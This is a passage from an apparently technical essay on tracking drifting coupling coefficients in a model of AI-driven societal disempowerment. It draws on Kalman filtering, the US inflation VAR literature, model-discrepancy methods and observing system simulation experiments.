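Most of the examples so far treat k2, the coupling from the economy to politics, as a fixed number that we estimate more accurately as data arrive, but k2 may itself change. Better AI could strengthen the coupling by making each dollar of campaign money more persuasive, and a new law limiting donations could weaken it. Voters might also weaken it by learning to discount political messages written by machines.

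A filter that assumes k2 is fixed gives old and new readings equal weight, so each new reading moves the estimate less than the last. After 40 equally precise quarterly readings, the next one moves the estimate about a fortieth of the way toward the new reading. If k2 jumped at that point, the estimate would need another 69 quarters, or about 17 years, to cover 63% of the jump.

### Speed and noise

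Econometricians usually handle this by letting the coefficient follow a random walk:

k2(t+1) = k2(t) + w(t)

Here w is a random change with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the drift rate. Any positive drift rate keeps the Kalman gain from shrinking to zero.

Suppose that each quarter supplies a direct but noisy estimate of k2, and that the drift rate is one tenth of the noise. If the noise variance is 1, the drift adds a variance of 0.01 each quarter. A reading reduces the forecast variance P to P / (P + 1), and in the long run the reduction and the addition balance:

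P = P / (P + 1) + 0.01, so P = 0.105

gain = 0.105 / (0.105 + 1) = 0.095

Each quarter, the estimate of k2 moves 9.5% of the way toward the new reading. After a sudden jump in k2, the gap between the estimate and the new value is therefore multiplied by 0.905 each quarter. After ten quarters, 0.905^10 = 0.37 of the gap remains, so the estimate reflects 63% of the jump.

A higher drift rate shortens the wait but makes the estimate noisier. The last column of the table gives the share of quarters in which the estimate would be above 0.10 even if the true k2 stayed at 0.08, assuming noise of 0.10 in each reading. When k1 and k3 are both 0.10, 0.10 is the threshold for a self-reinforcing loop.

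| Drift rate relative to noise | Gain | Quarters to reflect 63% of a jump | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 50 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 10 | 19% |
| 0.20 | 0.181 | 5 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 0.390 | 2 | 34% |

Real political data would give worse results than this, because readings of p contain little information about k2 while e is small. If e were 0.03 instead of 0.5, the noise in the value of k2 implied by each reading would be 17 times as large. With the same drift, a wait of ten quarters would become about 170 quarters, or more than 40 years.

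### Drifting coefficients and US inflation

Macroeconomists have argued for more than 20 years about whether relationships of this kind drifted in the postwar United States. Their main tool is the vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations in which each variable depends on recent values of all the variables. The three-index model is a small VAR in which the modeler has set most of the coefficients in advance.

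*Drifts and Volatilities* (Cogley and Sargent, 2003) fitted a VAR to quarterly inflation, unemployment and short-term interest rates from 1948 to 2000. Each of the three equations has a constant and two past values of each variable, and all 21 coefficients follow random walks. The sizes of the shocks also drift, because the logarithm of each shock variance follows its own random walk.

Cogley and Sargent wanted to know why inflation rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s. One explanation is bad policy, in which the Federal Reserve responded too weakly to inflation until Paul Volcker became its chairman. The other is bad luck, in which the shocks were larger. They found evidence of both. Core inflation, the level at which inflation would settle if the coefficients stopped changing, rose from about 1.5% in the early 1960s to about 8% in the late 1970s, then fell to around 3%. Inflation shocks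 also took longer to fade in the 1970s. Three combinations of the 21 coefficients accounted for about 95% of the drift.

Giorgio Primiceri fitted a similar model in 2005, with a prior that favored slower drift. According to QuantEcon's *Drifts and Volatilities*, an online lecture that re-estimates Cogley and Sargent's model, Primiceri concluded that monetary policy had changed but with little effect on the rest of the economy. His conclusion is closer to the bad-luck explanation.

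The re-estimation also suggests caution about precise probabilities. Economists call policy active if the central bank eventually raises interest rates by more than any rise in expected inflation. Cogley and Sargent put the probability of active policy at 21% in 1975, 92% in 1985 and 94% in 1995. With the same data and model, QuantEcon gets 29%, 74% and 69%. In both sets of estimates, active policy is much more likely in 1985 and 1995 than in 1975, but QuantEcon's leave more doubt about each year.

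One of Cogley and Sargent's assumptions would be a serious mistake in a model of disempowerment. They gave zero probability to coefficients that would make inflation explode, reasoning that no sensible central bank would choose a policy with that result. In QuantEcon's version, only about a fifth of unrestricted draws would have met this restriction at every date. A loop gain above 1 makes the three-index model explosive in the same sense, so a modeler who reused the code unchanged would rule out a self-reinforcing loop before looking at any data.

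### Did the coefficients change, or only the shocks?

An earlier 2001 version of Cogley and Sargent's model let coefficients drift but held the size of shocks constant. Christopher Sims and James Stock objected that this could make constant coefficients appear to drift.

For example, take the filter with a gain of 0.095 and a noise of 0.10, and suppose that k2 is constant and the current estimate is 0.08. A chaotic election year then triples the noise to 0.30, and a reading comes in 0.30 above the estimate. A filter that accounted for the extra noise would cut its gain to 0.012 and raise the estimate by only 0.003. With the old gain, the estimate rises to 0.109, above the threshold for a self-reinforcing loop, even though k2 has not changed.

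The same confusion affects estimates of how long shocks last. Suppose inflation each quarter equals ρ (rho) times last quarter's inflation plus a shock. Its variance is then the shock variance divided by 1 − ρ². If ρ starts at 0.5 and the variance of inflation quadruples, either the shocks have doubled in size or ρ has risen to 0.90. A modeler who assumes constant shocks will lean toward the second explanation even if the first is true. (A mechanism missing from the equations can also produce apparent drift.)

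Sims also pointed out that real-time estimates wander even when the true coefficient is constant. Cogley and Sargent therefore switched to estimates that use the whole record, including later data. With a drift rate of one tenth of the noise, using later data reduces the typical error from 0.31 to 0.22 of the noise, but early warnings have to be given before those data arrive and so are subject to the larger error.

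Cogley and Sargent found that much of their earlier evidence for drifting coefficients survived when they allowed shock sizes to change. Sims and Zha (2005), in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, cite Cogley and Sargent's two papers as an example of how strongly assuming constant shock sizes can bias results.

Sims and Zha used regime switching instead of random walks. In their model, the economy is in one of a few hidden regimes and has some probability each month of moving to another. They fitted several versions to six monthly US series from 1959 to 2003 and compared them by the log marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data and penalizes unnecessary parameters. A difference of 10 or more is very strong evidence for the version with the higher value.

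| What changes between regimes | Number of regimes | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 12,998 |
| Shock sizes and the policy rule | 4 | 13,480 |
| Shock sizes only | 4 | 13,467 |
| Shock sizes only | 9 | 13,544 |

The best model had nine regimes that differed only in the size of the shocks. But with two, three or four regimes, letting the policy rule change as well improved the fit. The model in which only shock sizes changed did best overall because it benefited from more regimes. Its fit dipped slightly with five regimes and then rose to a peak with nine, while adding a fifth regime made the fit much worse when the policy rule could also change. For modelers who use this approach with far less data, a penalty for extra parameters can decide the result.

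 Model comparisons of this kind therefore say as much about how many parameters a record can support as about whether policy changed.

Sims and Zha also simulated 1961–1987 as if the Federal Reserve had followed the policy rule that prevailed under Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987. Inflation still rose and fell almost as it had in reality. When they doubled that rule's response to inflation, inflation stayed much lower in the 1970s and early 1980s, and growth was considerably slower. So policy could have made a difference in their model, but the policy changes they detected were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation.

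Standard statistical tests had also failed to find changes in the coefficients. To check how often such tests detect drift when it exists, Cogley and Sargent simulated 10,000 histories from their own model, in which the coefficients drift. The test Ben Bernanke and Ilian Mihov had used in earlier work, which found no drift, detected it in only 11% to 17% of the simulations when applied to a single equation, and in 25% when applied to the whole VAR. A different test detected drift in the inflation equation in 71% of the simulations, and it rejected constant coefficients on the real data.

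The two sides agree more than their summaries suggest, as Sims and Zha remark about the wider literature. Both find large changes in the size of shocks, and they disagree mainly about how much changes in the coefficients contributed. A societal model should allow for both kinds of change, because changes in volatility show up in data much sooner than changes in a coupling.

### Choosing the drift rate

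Cogley and Sargent started from a prior with very little drift. Its quarterly drift rate was about 2% of the uncertainty left in the coefficients after a fit to data from 1948 to 1958, which would add up to only about a quarter of that uncertainty over the next 42 years. They gave the prior as little weight as they could, and the estimated drift was much faster. In QuantEcon's re-estimation, the total drift variance was about 26 times the prior's scale. Cogley and Sargent say that a prior with substantial weight would have made the drift negligible. They had 168 quarters of data on three well-measured variables, so the prior should matter far more for a modeler with 20 yearly readings of politics.

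Maximum likelihood tends to put the drift rate at exactly zero, so it doesn't reliably avoid this choice. The drift rate is a variance and can't be negative. If the drift is small, the data will often happen to vary less over the long run than a constant coefficient would predict, and the best allowed estimate is then zero.

Stock and Watson, in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, calculated how often maximum likelihood estimates exactly zero drift when the coefficient is drifting, for the case where the coefficient is simply the average level of a series. The frequency depends on the true drift ratio multiplied by the number of readings. With a ratio of 0.1 and 40 quarterly readings, the product is 4, and the estimate is zero 72% or 40% of the time, depending on how the method treats the starting value. With ten readings, the product is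 1 and the figures are 91% and 60%, but these are rough because the calculation assumes long records.

Stock and Watson's alternative starts with a test of whether the coefficient is constant. Larger drift produces larger test statistics, so they tabulated the median statistic for each amount of drift. The modeler then picks the drift whose median matches the statistic from the real data. For example, a statistic of 5.0 on one common test corresponds to a product of about 4.2, or a drift ratio of about 0.10 with 40 quarters of data. The resulting estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. It can still be zero, but this happens less than a third of the time when the true product is 4.

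The choice of method changed the estimated trend in US GDP growth per person from 1947 to 1995. One version of maximum likelihood gave a drift estimate of zero, which implies trend growth of 1.8% a year throughout. The largest median-unbiased estimate implies that trend growth fell from about 2.3% a year in the 1950s to 1.4% in the early 1990s. The 90% interval for the drift rate included zero, so the slowdown was plausible but not certain.

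For k2, I would not trust any single estimate of the drift rate.

A safer approach is to run the filter at several drift rates, such as the five in the first table, and report how much the answer changes.

### Alternatives to a random walk

Regime switching works well when a coupling jumps between a few familiar settings, for example when one government limits corporate donations and the next removes the limits. It suits AI progress less well, since the technology is unlikely to return to an earlier state. A random walk lets the coupling take values it has never had before, but it tracks sudden jumps poorly.

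If the modeler knows when a jump might occur, a simple fix is to raise the drift rate for that quarter only. In the earlier example, suppose a new law takes effect. Raising the drift rate for that quarter from 0.1 times the noise to 1 times the noise increases the gain from 0.095 to 0.52. The first reading under the law then moves the estimate about halfway to that reading, and the gain falls back over the following quarters.

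A forgetting factor reduces the weight of every past reading by a fixed percentage each quarter. It gives nearly the same result as a random walk and takes less work. With a factor of 0.905, a reading from a year ago has 67% of the weight of a new one, and a reading from five years ago has 14%. The modeler still has to choose the factor, which amounts to choosing the drift rate.

When many coefficients might drift, shrinkage priors help by pulling each drift rate toward zero unless the data clearly favor movement. Cogley and Sargent's finding that a few combinations of coefficients account for most of the drift gives some support to this approach, which also limits the number of quantities to estimate. A VAR with two lags has 21 coefficients with three variables and 78 with six, and Del Negro (2003) warns that the computational burden of Cogley and Sargent's method grows quickly with the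 number of variables and lags. On a short record, however, strong shrinkage can hide real drift, much as maximum likelihood does.

A modeler can also tie the coupling to something observable, for example by making k2 rise with the share of firms that use AI. The modeler can then update the estimate as soon as adoption changes, without waiting for political data. But if adoption has no effect on k2, the estimate will show changes that never happened.

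### Effects on forecasts

Drifting coefficients can improve forecasts. Antonello D'Agostino, Luca Gambetti and Domenico Giannone (2013) simulated real-time forecasts of US inflation, unemployment and interest rates. A vector autoregression (VAR) with drifting coefficients and changing shock sizes predicted inflation much more accurately than VARs with fixed coefficients. Because the model added both features at once, we can't credit drift with all of the improvement.

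The case for letting shock sizes change over time is stronger. *Bayesian Model Comparison for Large Bayesian VARs after the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that this clearly improves the fit to two sets of US data, one of them with 180 variables up to the end of 2023. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reports that the pandemic's extreme figures strongly affected the estimated parameters of standard models, while forecasts from models with changing volatility reacted less. The best model in the paper also allowed for brief spikes in volatility. A societal model will probably need the same protection against an unusual election or a financial crash.

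Work on productivity is more directly relevant to AI. In *The structural dynamics of US output and inflation*, Gambetti, Pappa and Canova (2005) used a VAR with drifting coefficients to study technology shocks (unexpected changes in productivity). They found that both the size of these shocks and how they spread through the economy had changed over time. If the effects of earlier technologies were not constant, there is little reason to expect u or k1 to stay constant during a much faster change.

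### Responses to a new policy

Even a perfectly tracked coupling describes only how people behaved under past policies. Robert Lucas made this objection to economic models in 1976. In the 1960s, data seemed to show that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Once governments tried this, people came to expect the inflation, and the trade-off got worse.

Frequent re-estimation partly protects a model against changing couplings. QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation* describes one account in which policymakers kept using the methods Lucas criticized, re-estimating the trade-off between inflation and unemployment and aiming for lower inflation as the estimates worsened. On this account, re-estimation worked, but only after years of high inflation.

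Sims and Zha treat the size of Lucas's effect as an empirical question. If people already know that policies come and go, a new one may not change their behavior much, and a model with constant coefficients may be accurate enough. In their comparison, versions in which private behavior changed fitted worse than the best alternatives, though they note that having too many parameters could explain this. Their argument is weaker for AI policy, because many proposed laws would have no precedent in the data.

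Suppose the tracked value of k2 is 0.12 and k1 and k3 are both 0.10, so the loop gain is 1.2. A legislature caps corporate donations, expecting k2 to halve and the loop gain to fall to 0.6. But companies could move the money into trade associations and their own lobbying staff, leaving k2 at 0.11 and the loop gain at 1.1. Data from before the cap fit both outcomes equally well, so the filter can start to distinguish them only once the law is in force. With its own gain of 0.095, the filter would take two and a half years to register most of the change.

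## Finding out that the model itself is wrong

A filter can work perfectly on good data and still give the wrong coupling, because the estimate also absorbs whatever the equations leave out. Modelers call this parameter compensation. Suppose the true k2 is 0.10, the economic index e stays at 0.5, and a trend unrelated to the economy adds 0.02 a year to p. The model has no term for the trend:

truth: p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.9 p(t) + 0.07

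model: p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + k2 × 0.5

The two match exactly when k2 is 0.14, so the filter settles there. With k1 and k3 at 0.10, the estimated loop gain is 1.4, but the true value is 1.0. The table shows the average result with the prior and noise figures from the ensemble Kalman example.

| Years of data | Estimate of k2 | Stated standard deviation | Loop gain | Stated probability that the gain is above 1 |
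|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.041 | 1.1 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.019 | 1.3 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.013 | 1.4 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 1.4 | over 99.99% |

More data narrow the filter's uncertainty around the wrong answer. The earlier likelihood profiles avoided this by including v, the effect of other causes on politics, but including it made the interval for k2 far wider.

In the United States, the missing trend could be a long decline in trust, gerrymandering, or court rulings that loosened limits on campaign money. Leaving resistance out of the model has the opposite effect. *Why do we need social singularity?* mentions strikes by creative workers, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data. If a public backlash lowered p by 0.02 a year, the filter's estimates would settle at 0.06 for k2 and 0.6 for the loop gain. The society would look safe, and nobody would know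 that its safety depended on the backlash continuing.

Compensation does little harm to forecasts while conditions stay the same, and some modelers use it on purpose. *An efficient and robust estimation of spatio-temporally distributed parameters in dynamic models* (2023) represents systematic model errors by letting parameters vary over space and time. But suppose conditions change because a legislature passes a law that halves k2. The model with k2 at 0.14 predicts that the yearly push on p will fall from 0.07 to 0.035 and that p will eventually settle at 0.35. The push actually falls to 0.045, and p settles at 0.45.

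Climate modelers have the same problem with many more parameters. In *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026) estimated 34 parameters of an atmosphere model from 100 runs. They found that the usual way to handle an error in the equations, accepting a larger mismatch with the data, pushed the parameters toward compensating for the error. They instead drop any observation that no parameter setting can match, and rely on neighboring regions to supply some of the lost information. A societal modeler who drops their only political indicator has no neighboring regions to supply what was lost.

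### Adding a discrepancy term

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to write the model's error into the equation:

observation = model output(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here θ stands for the parameters and x for the conditions, such as the year or the level of e. The discrepancy, δ(x), is the gap between model and reality that would remain even with the true parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves that usually favors smooth ones.

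O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, explains the need for a discrepancy term with a machine that turns effort into work. The model is a straight line, work = β × effort, and the true β is 0.65. Friction makes the real machine fall further below the line as effort rises. Without a discrepancy term, unlimited data give a β of 0.605 if effort ranges from 0.1 to 2 and 0.529 if it ranges from 2 to 6, with a standard error of zero in both cases.

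Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) added the discrepancy term δ in *Learning about physical parameters*. With a generic prior for δ, the model made good predictions within the range of the data, but the estimate of β became much less certain and still missed the true value. They recovered the true β only when the prior reflected a realistic effect of friction, with the discrepancy zero at zero effort and more negative as effort increases.

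The reason is that for every value of θ, some δ makes the sum fit perfectly. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) therefore advises that the prior must tightly constrain at least one of θ and δ. In the running example, the discrepancy is v, and even unlimited data determine only that 0.5 × k2 + v = 0.07. The table shows what two modelers would conclude from such data if their priors for k2 were 0.10 ± 0.05 and 0.05 ± 0.05.

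| Prior for v | First modeler's k2 | Second modeler's k2 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No term for v | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0 |
| 0 ± 0.01 | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.019 |
| 0 ± 0.05 | 0.108 | 0.068 | 0.045 |
| 0.02 ± 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.010 |

A vague prior for v leaves each modeler close to where they started. The first modeler's 0.108 looks good only because that modeler's prior happened to be centered on the truth. Good information about v leads both modelers to the right answer, but it has to come from somewhere else, such as how fast p was rising before AI could replace many workers.

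A recent statistical method doesn't remove this requirement. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a discrepancy that can contain only patterns the parameters can't produce, which makes the answer unique. But when e is steady, k2 produces the same pattern as a constant push, so the method would return 0.14.

Comparing several cases is more promising. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) fits a simplified model of blood flow to simulated data for several individuals. Without a discrepancy term to account for the model's errors, the fits underestimated both physical parameters. With a separate discrepancy term for each individual, the estimated ranges included the true values, though they were sometimes wide. Assuming the same discrepancy for everyone reduced the uncertainty by 34% for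 one parameter and 47% for the other. Modelers could pool data from several countries in the same way if their model omitted the same forces in each country.

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term when the errors left after fitting form a smooth or correlated pattern. In the running example, the errors form no pattern because k2 has already absorbed the trend, so a societal modeler should include the term from the start.

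### Bias-aware assimilation

Dee, in *Bias and data assimilation*, calls ordinary filters "bias-blind" because they are designed to correct random errors. A bias-aware filter also estimates the systematic part of the forecast error. In its simplest form, for p:

corrected forecast = forecast − b

new b = old b − g × (reading − corrected forecast)

Here b is the estimated bias, and g is a small number that controls how quickly b changes. If the modeler fixes k2 at 0.10, b gradually approaches −0.02, the negative of the missing push.

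Dee also shows how a biased model can create a false trend. In an artificial record, accurate observations become more frequent partway through, and the average error of the estimates falls from 0.21 to 0.11. Someone reading the estimates would think the climate had changed. With bias correction, the average error is 0.02 in both periods. A political survey that went from yearly to quarterly could produce a similar false shift in p.

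The modeler must decide whether the bias comes from the model or the data, choose a form for it (such as constant or seasonal), and have an unbiased reference. Dee and Todling (1999), in *Data Assimilation in the Presence of Forecast Bias*, used weather balloons as their reference and almost eliminated a moisture bias wherever they had observations. There is no comparable reference for political influence. If the modeler blames the wrong source, the filter will pull the estimates toward the one that is actually biased, so Dee suggests that a bias-blind filter may be safest when the source is uncertain.

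Even the European weather center struggled to separate model error from other errors. Laloyaux and Bonavita report in *Improving the handling of model bias in data assimilation* that a scheme used there since 2009 had brought little benefit. It assumed that model errors had about the same spatial scale as errors in the starting conditions, so it couldn't tell them apart. When the researchers instead assumed that model errors covered larger areas and changed more slowly, temperature biases in the stratosphere fell by up to 50%. The coupling and the trend would need to differ in a similar way to be told apart, for example if e fluctuated while the trend stayed steady.

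Fowler (2024), in *On the robustness of methods to account for background bias*, examines the cruder option of increasing the forecast's stated uncertainty according to the size of the bias. This gives the data more weight and doesn't require knowing the direction of the bias. In the running example, with k2 fixed at 0.10, it would roughly halve the bias that remains in p after an update, but it wouldn't correct k2. Fowler finds that a wrong estimate of the bias affects this method much less than it affects explicit correction, but that biased observations affect it more.

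Forecasts can improve without showing what the model is missing. Pei and Shaman (2017), in *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks*, studied how errors grow in an influenza model and counteracted that growth. Their retrospective forecasts for 95 US cities improved substantially at lead times of up to 10 weeks. A societal modeler could counteract errors in p the same way and still not know whether a trend or a stronger coupling had caused them.

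### Checking the innovations

According to *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026), if a linear model and its noise figures are right, the innovations should average zero, be uncorrelated over time, and have the spread that the filter predicted.

The average is the easiest to check. If the modeler fixes k2 at 0.10, the innovations in the running example soon average about 0.04, which is one standard deviation, and after ten readings that average is about three standard errors from zero. If k2 is free to change, the filter raises it and the warning fades, so it helps to run a second copy of the filter with the couplings frozen at their prior values. A warning from that copy would show that something is wrong, but not whether k2 is too low or a trend is missing.

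A problem can also start partway through a record. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) tests the average of recent innovations over a sliding window, so that a long quiet period doesn't hide a new disturbance.

The next check is whether innovations are correlated over time. For example, a backlash that lasts four years and then fades would leave a run of negative innovations. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves that in a linear system with constant coefficients, innovations are correlated over time exactly when the process noise is, as long as the measurement noise is uncorrelated over time and independent of the process noise. With only 20 yearly readings, however, the correlation between one innovation and the next has to exceed about 0.44 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

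A filter can also fail this check and still be useful. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) found correlated innovations in its vaccination data. The correlation came from a predictable error in interpolating the data, so the estimates of the epidemic remained accurate.

To check the spread, the modeler divides each squared innovation by the variance the filter predicted. With one indicator, the results should average 1. With 20 readings, a correct filter could easily produce an average from 0.5 to 1.7, so the check detects only large mistakes. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) describes how discarding surprising readings weakens the check further. If a modeler discarded every innovation larger than two standard deviations, the average would be about 0.77 even with a perfect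 filter.

Estimating the noise from the same data can also hide errors in the model. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) found that, without a discrepancy term, the estimated measurement noise grew as the model became more wrong. The innovations can then have the predicted spread simply because the modeler fitted that spread to them.

None of these checks measures hidden states directly. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a simulated drone tracker whose spread statistic averaged 0.55 when it should have been 3, which suggested that the filter's stated uncertainty was too large. But relative to that uncertainty, the squared errors in the drone's estimated position and motion were almost six times too large. The researchers could detect this only because they knew where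 the simulated drone was, and we can't run the same check on p because nobody knows its true value.

### Other periods, indicators and countries

An estimate that has absorbed the effect of an omitted cause should change with conditions. In the running example, the filter's estimate of k2 settles at 0.10 + 0.02 / e, which is 0.14 when e is 0.5 and 0.18 when e is 0.25. A modeler can therefore check for an omitted cause by comparing estimates of k2 from two periods with different values of e. With a decade of data at each value, though, the estimates would differ by only about 1.3 standard errors.

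The same comparison works with two indicators. *CLUBB-SILHS* (2017) describes how Golaz and colleagues fitted a cloud model separately to two sets of data. If no single value of a parameter fits both, the model must have a related structural error. For k2, the two indicators might be a survey of how much influence people feel they have and a record of which policies governments adopt. A disagreement could also come from a faulty observation operator, so the modeler would have to check the operator first.

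Predicting withheld data is a stricter test in principle, but withholding the last five years wouldn't help here, because the wrong model predicts those years as well as the right one as long as e stays at 0.5. Data from a country with a different e would be more informative. Suppose another country has an e of 0.2 and the same trend. The wrong model predicts that p will settle at 0.28, but the true value is 0.40. That gap is four times the observation error of a single reading, which is 0.03. However, the test assumes that both countries have the same coupling and trend, which may not be true.

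Some errors pass every check. A steady trend goes undetected if e never changes and no other country is comparable, and bias shared by all the indicators can also go undetected. The most serious case is probably a mechanism that hasn't started yet. If voters tolerate lost influence until p reaches 0.4 and then revolt, data collected while p is below 0.4 contain no information about the revolt.

### Running rival models

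A modeler who doubts the equations can run several versions at once, for example one with the original ring, one with a trend and one with a backlash. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes influenza forecasters combining models in real time. The Bayesian method gives each model a prior weight, then updates the weights as a particle filter does, according to how probable the new figure was under each model.

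These weights compare the candidates only with one another. Suppose one model fixes k2 at 0.14, another fixes it at 0.10, and neither has a trend. Once both filters have settled, ten typical readings raise the first model's weight from 50% to over 99%. Both models are wrong, but the second, whose weight falls below 1%, has the correct coupling. Adding a third model, with k2 at 0.10 and a trend of 0.02, would help only partly. As long as e stays at 0.5, its forecasts are identical to the first model's, so new readings would not change their weights relative to each other.

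An alternative called stacking chooses the model weights that give the best combined forecast, without assuming that one of the candidates is true. It usually avoids putting all the weight on one wrong model, but it can't make up for a mechanism that every candidate omits. For a decision about k2, the range of the models is more useful than their average. In this example, the modeler should report that loop gains of 1.0 and 1.4 fit the data equally well.

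### Do any equations for society deserve this?

A critic could accept all these methods and still reject the project, because the methods only improve the numbers in equations that nobody has good reason to believe. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raises a version of this objection to verbal scenarios of gradual disempowerment. Jedlička argues that in these scenarios feedback only makes things worse and people hardly resist. Yet English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals who may be better able to organize. The scenarios also have much the same outcome everywhere, although the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions.

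Jedlička's most original point is that people respond to what they expect AI to do. If enough people believe that a dangerous threshold is near, their response could redirect AI development before any such threshold is reached. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

The criticism of the feedback is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss how systems can restrain one another, but it applies to the three-index model with positive couplings, where damping is the only resistance. It applies even more strongly to Sahoo, who finds that standard safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but never prevent it. Since the capacity equation leaves out recovery, that result is weak evidence about whether safeguards would work.

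The best reply is that flaws in an explicit model are at least visible. Anyone who reads Sahoo's equation can spot the omission, whereas a verbal scenario can leave the matter vague. A modeler can also test several of Jedlička's objections by changing the equation, for example by making k2 negative for voters who push back or by giving each country its own couplings. Jedlička concedes that the critique is not a complete predictive model, so it does not yet offer rival forecasts to compare.

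This reply is convincing about the equations but much less so about the data. The model with k2 at 0.14 is wrong but can pass every check for decades. Meanwhile, it gives a probability of 99.8%, which a verbal scenario would rarely do, and policymakers may well take it seriously. The reply is weakest on social singularity, because past data would contain little information about an unprecedented reaction to AI.

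The equations are still useful for short-term forecasts, which new data can prove wrong within a year or two, and for finding out which assumptions change the answer. A loop gain from a single model deserves much less trust. Anyone who publishes one should also publish the values from rival models that include a trend or a backlash, even if the range is too wide to tell whether the loop feeds itself.

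## Deciding which new indicators to collect

Better data could narrow that range, but a new survey or audit takes years to build up a useful record. Modelers can estimate beforehand how much the new data would help. Meteorologists do this for proposed satellites with an observing system simulation experiment (OSSE). The US Code requires one before the government acquires a major observing system with a lifetime cost above $500 million.

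### How an OSSE works

Hoffman and Atlas (2016), in *Future Observing System Simulation Experiments*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run a very detailed weather model for a long period and treat the result, called the nature run, as the true atmosphere.
2. Sample the nature run as existing and proposed instruments would, with realistic gaps, random errors and systematic errors.
3. Assimilate the samples with a different, usually coarser model, once with the proposed instrument and once without it.
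4. Compare both sets of forecasts with the nature run. The difference in accuracy is the instrument's estimated benefit.

Most OSSEs before the 1980s used the same model for the truth and the forecasts. Meteorologists call this an identical twin, and it typically made new instruments look too good. The same would happen with the three-index model. With e at 0.5, a filter whose equations match the artificial truth would typically estimate k2 with an error of about 0.009 after 20 years. If the truth also includes the trend from the earlier example, which the filter's model omits, the average error is 0.039.

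An identical-twin test could also lead to choosing the wrong indicator. If the model assumes that only the economy affects politics, data on public trust will have no value in the test, and another measure of p will score higher. But if there is actually a hidden trend, another measure of p will only narrow the filter's uncertainty around the wrong coupling, while data on trust might reveal the trend.

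The forecast model should differ from the model that produces the nature run about as much as it differs from reality. Hoffman and Atlas report a check in which one forecast model predicted both the nature run and the real atmosphere. It did slightly better on the nature run, but its errors grew at similar rates in both. A societal modeler could compare a filter's errors on a simulated labor share with its errors on the real one.

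Meteorologists can also check the simulation using existing instruments. They remove one from the real forecasting system, measure how much the forecasts worsen, and repeat the removal in the simulation. If the simulated forecasts worsen twice as much as the real ones, meteorologists can halve the predicted benefit of the new instrument. According to Hoffman and Atlas, real data collected after launch confirmed OSSE predictions about the relative value of two satellite wind instruments and the benefit of an infrared sounder called AIRS.

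Sampling is harder to simulate realistically when people decide where to measure. Ships avoid storms, for example, so a simulation that copies real ship routes may send ships through simulated storms they would have avoided. Firms that have replaced many workers with AI may likewise avoid a survey about it, and a simulation with random non-response would not reproduce this.

*On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) adds that an OSSE measures an instrument's value to today's assimilation system, and the instrument may be more or less valuable to a later system. AIRS had 2,378 channels, but the US system that Hoffman and Atlas describe used only 145 of them. Similarly, a filter can't use a societal indicator until someone writes an observation operator for it.

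Climate researchers have begun to apply OSSEs to slower changes. In *Climate Observing System Simulation Experiments*, Weatherhead (2016) proposed them for long-term observations. *Predictability of climate tipping focusing on the internal variability of the Earth* (2024) pairs a "true" model with an imperfect one to study tipping points. I found no OSSE for indicators of disempowerment.

### A test of twelve satellites

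In 2017, Congress ordered an observing system simulation experiment (OSSE) for radio occultation, a technique that measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. *An Observing System Simulation Experiment with a Constellation of Radio Occultation Satellites* (Cucurull, Atlas and colleagues, 2018) simulated 12 receiving satellites that together supplied about 12,000 soundings a day. In the simulation, the satellites extended useful forecasts by 12.1 hours in the tropics. Outside the tropics, the gain was 5.9 hours in the Southern Hemisphere and only 0.6 hours in the Northern Hemisphere.

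An older, simpler OSSE had found larger benefits outside the tropics. Error-free soundings improved a standard score for five-day forecasts by 1.1% in the north and 2.7% in the south in that system, compared with 0.2% and 1.3% in the newer one. Cucurull and colleagues suggest that the new satellites may have had less to improve because the newer system had better assimilation and more realistic errors in the other data.

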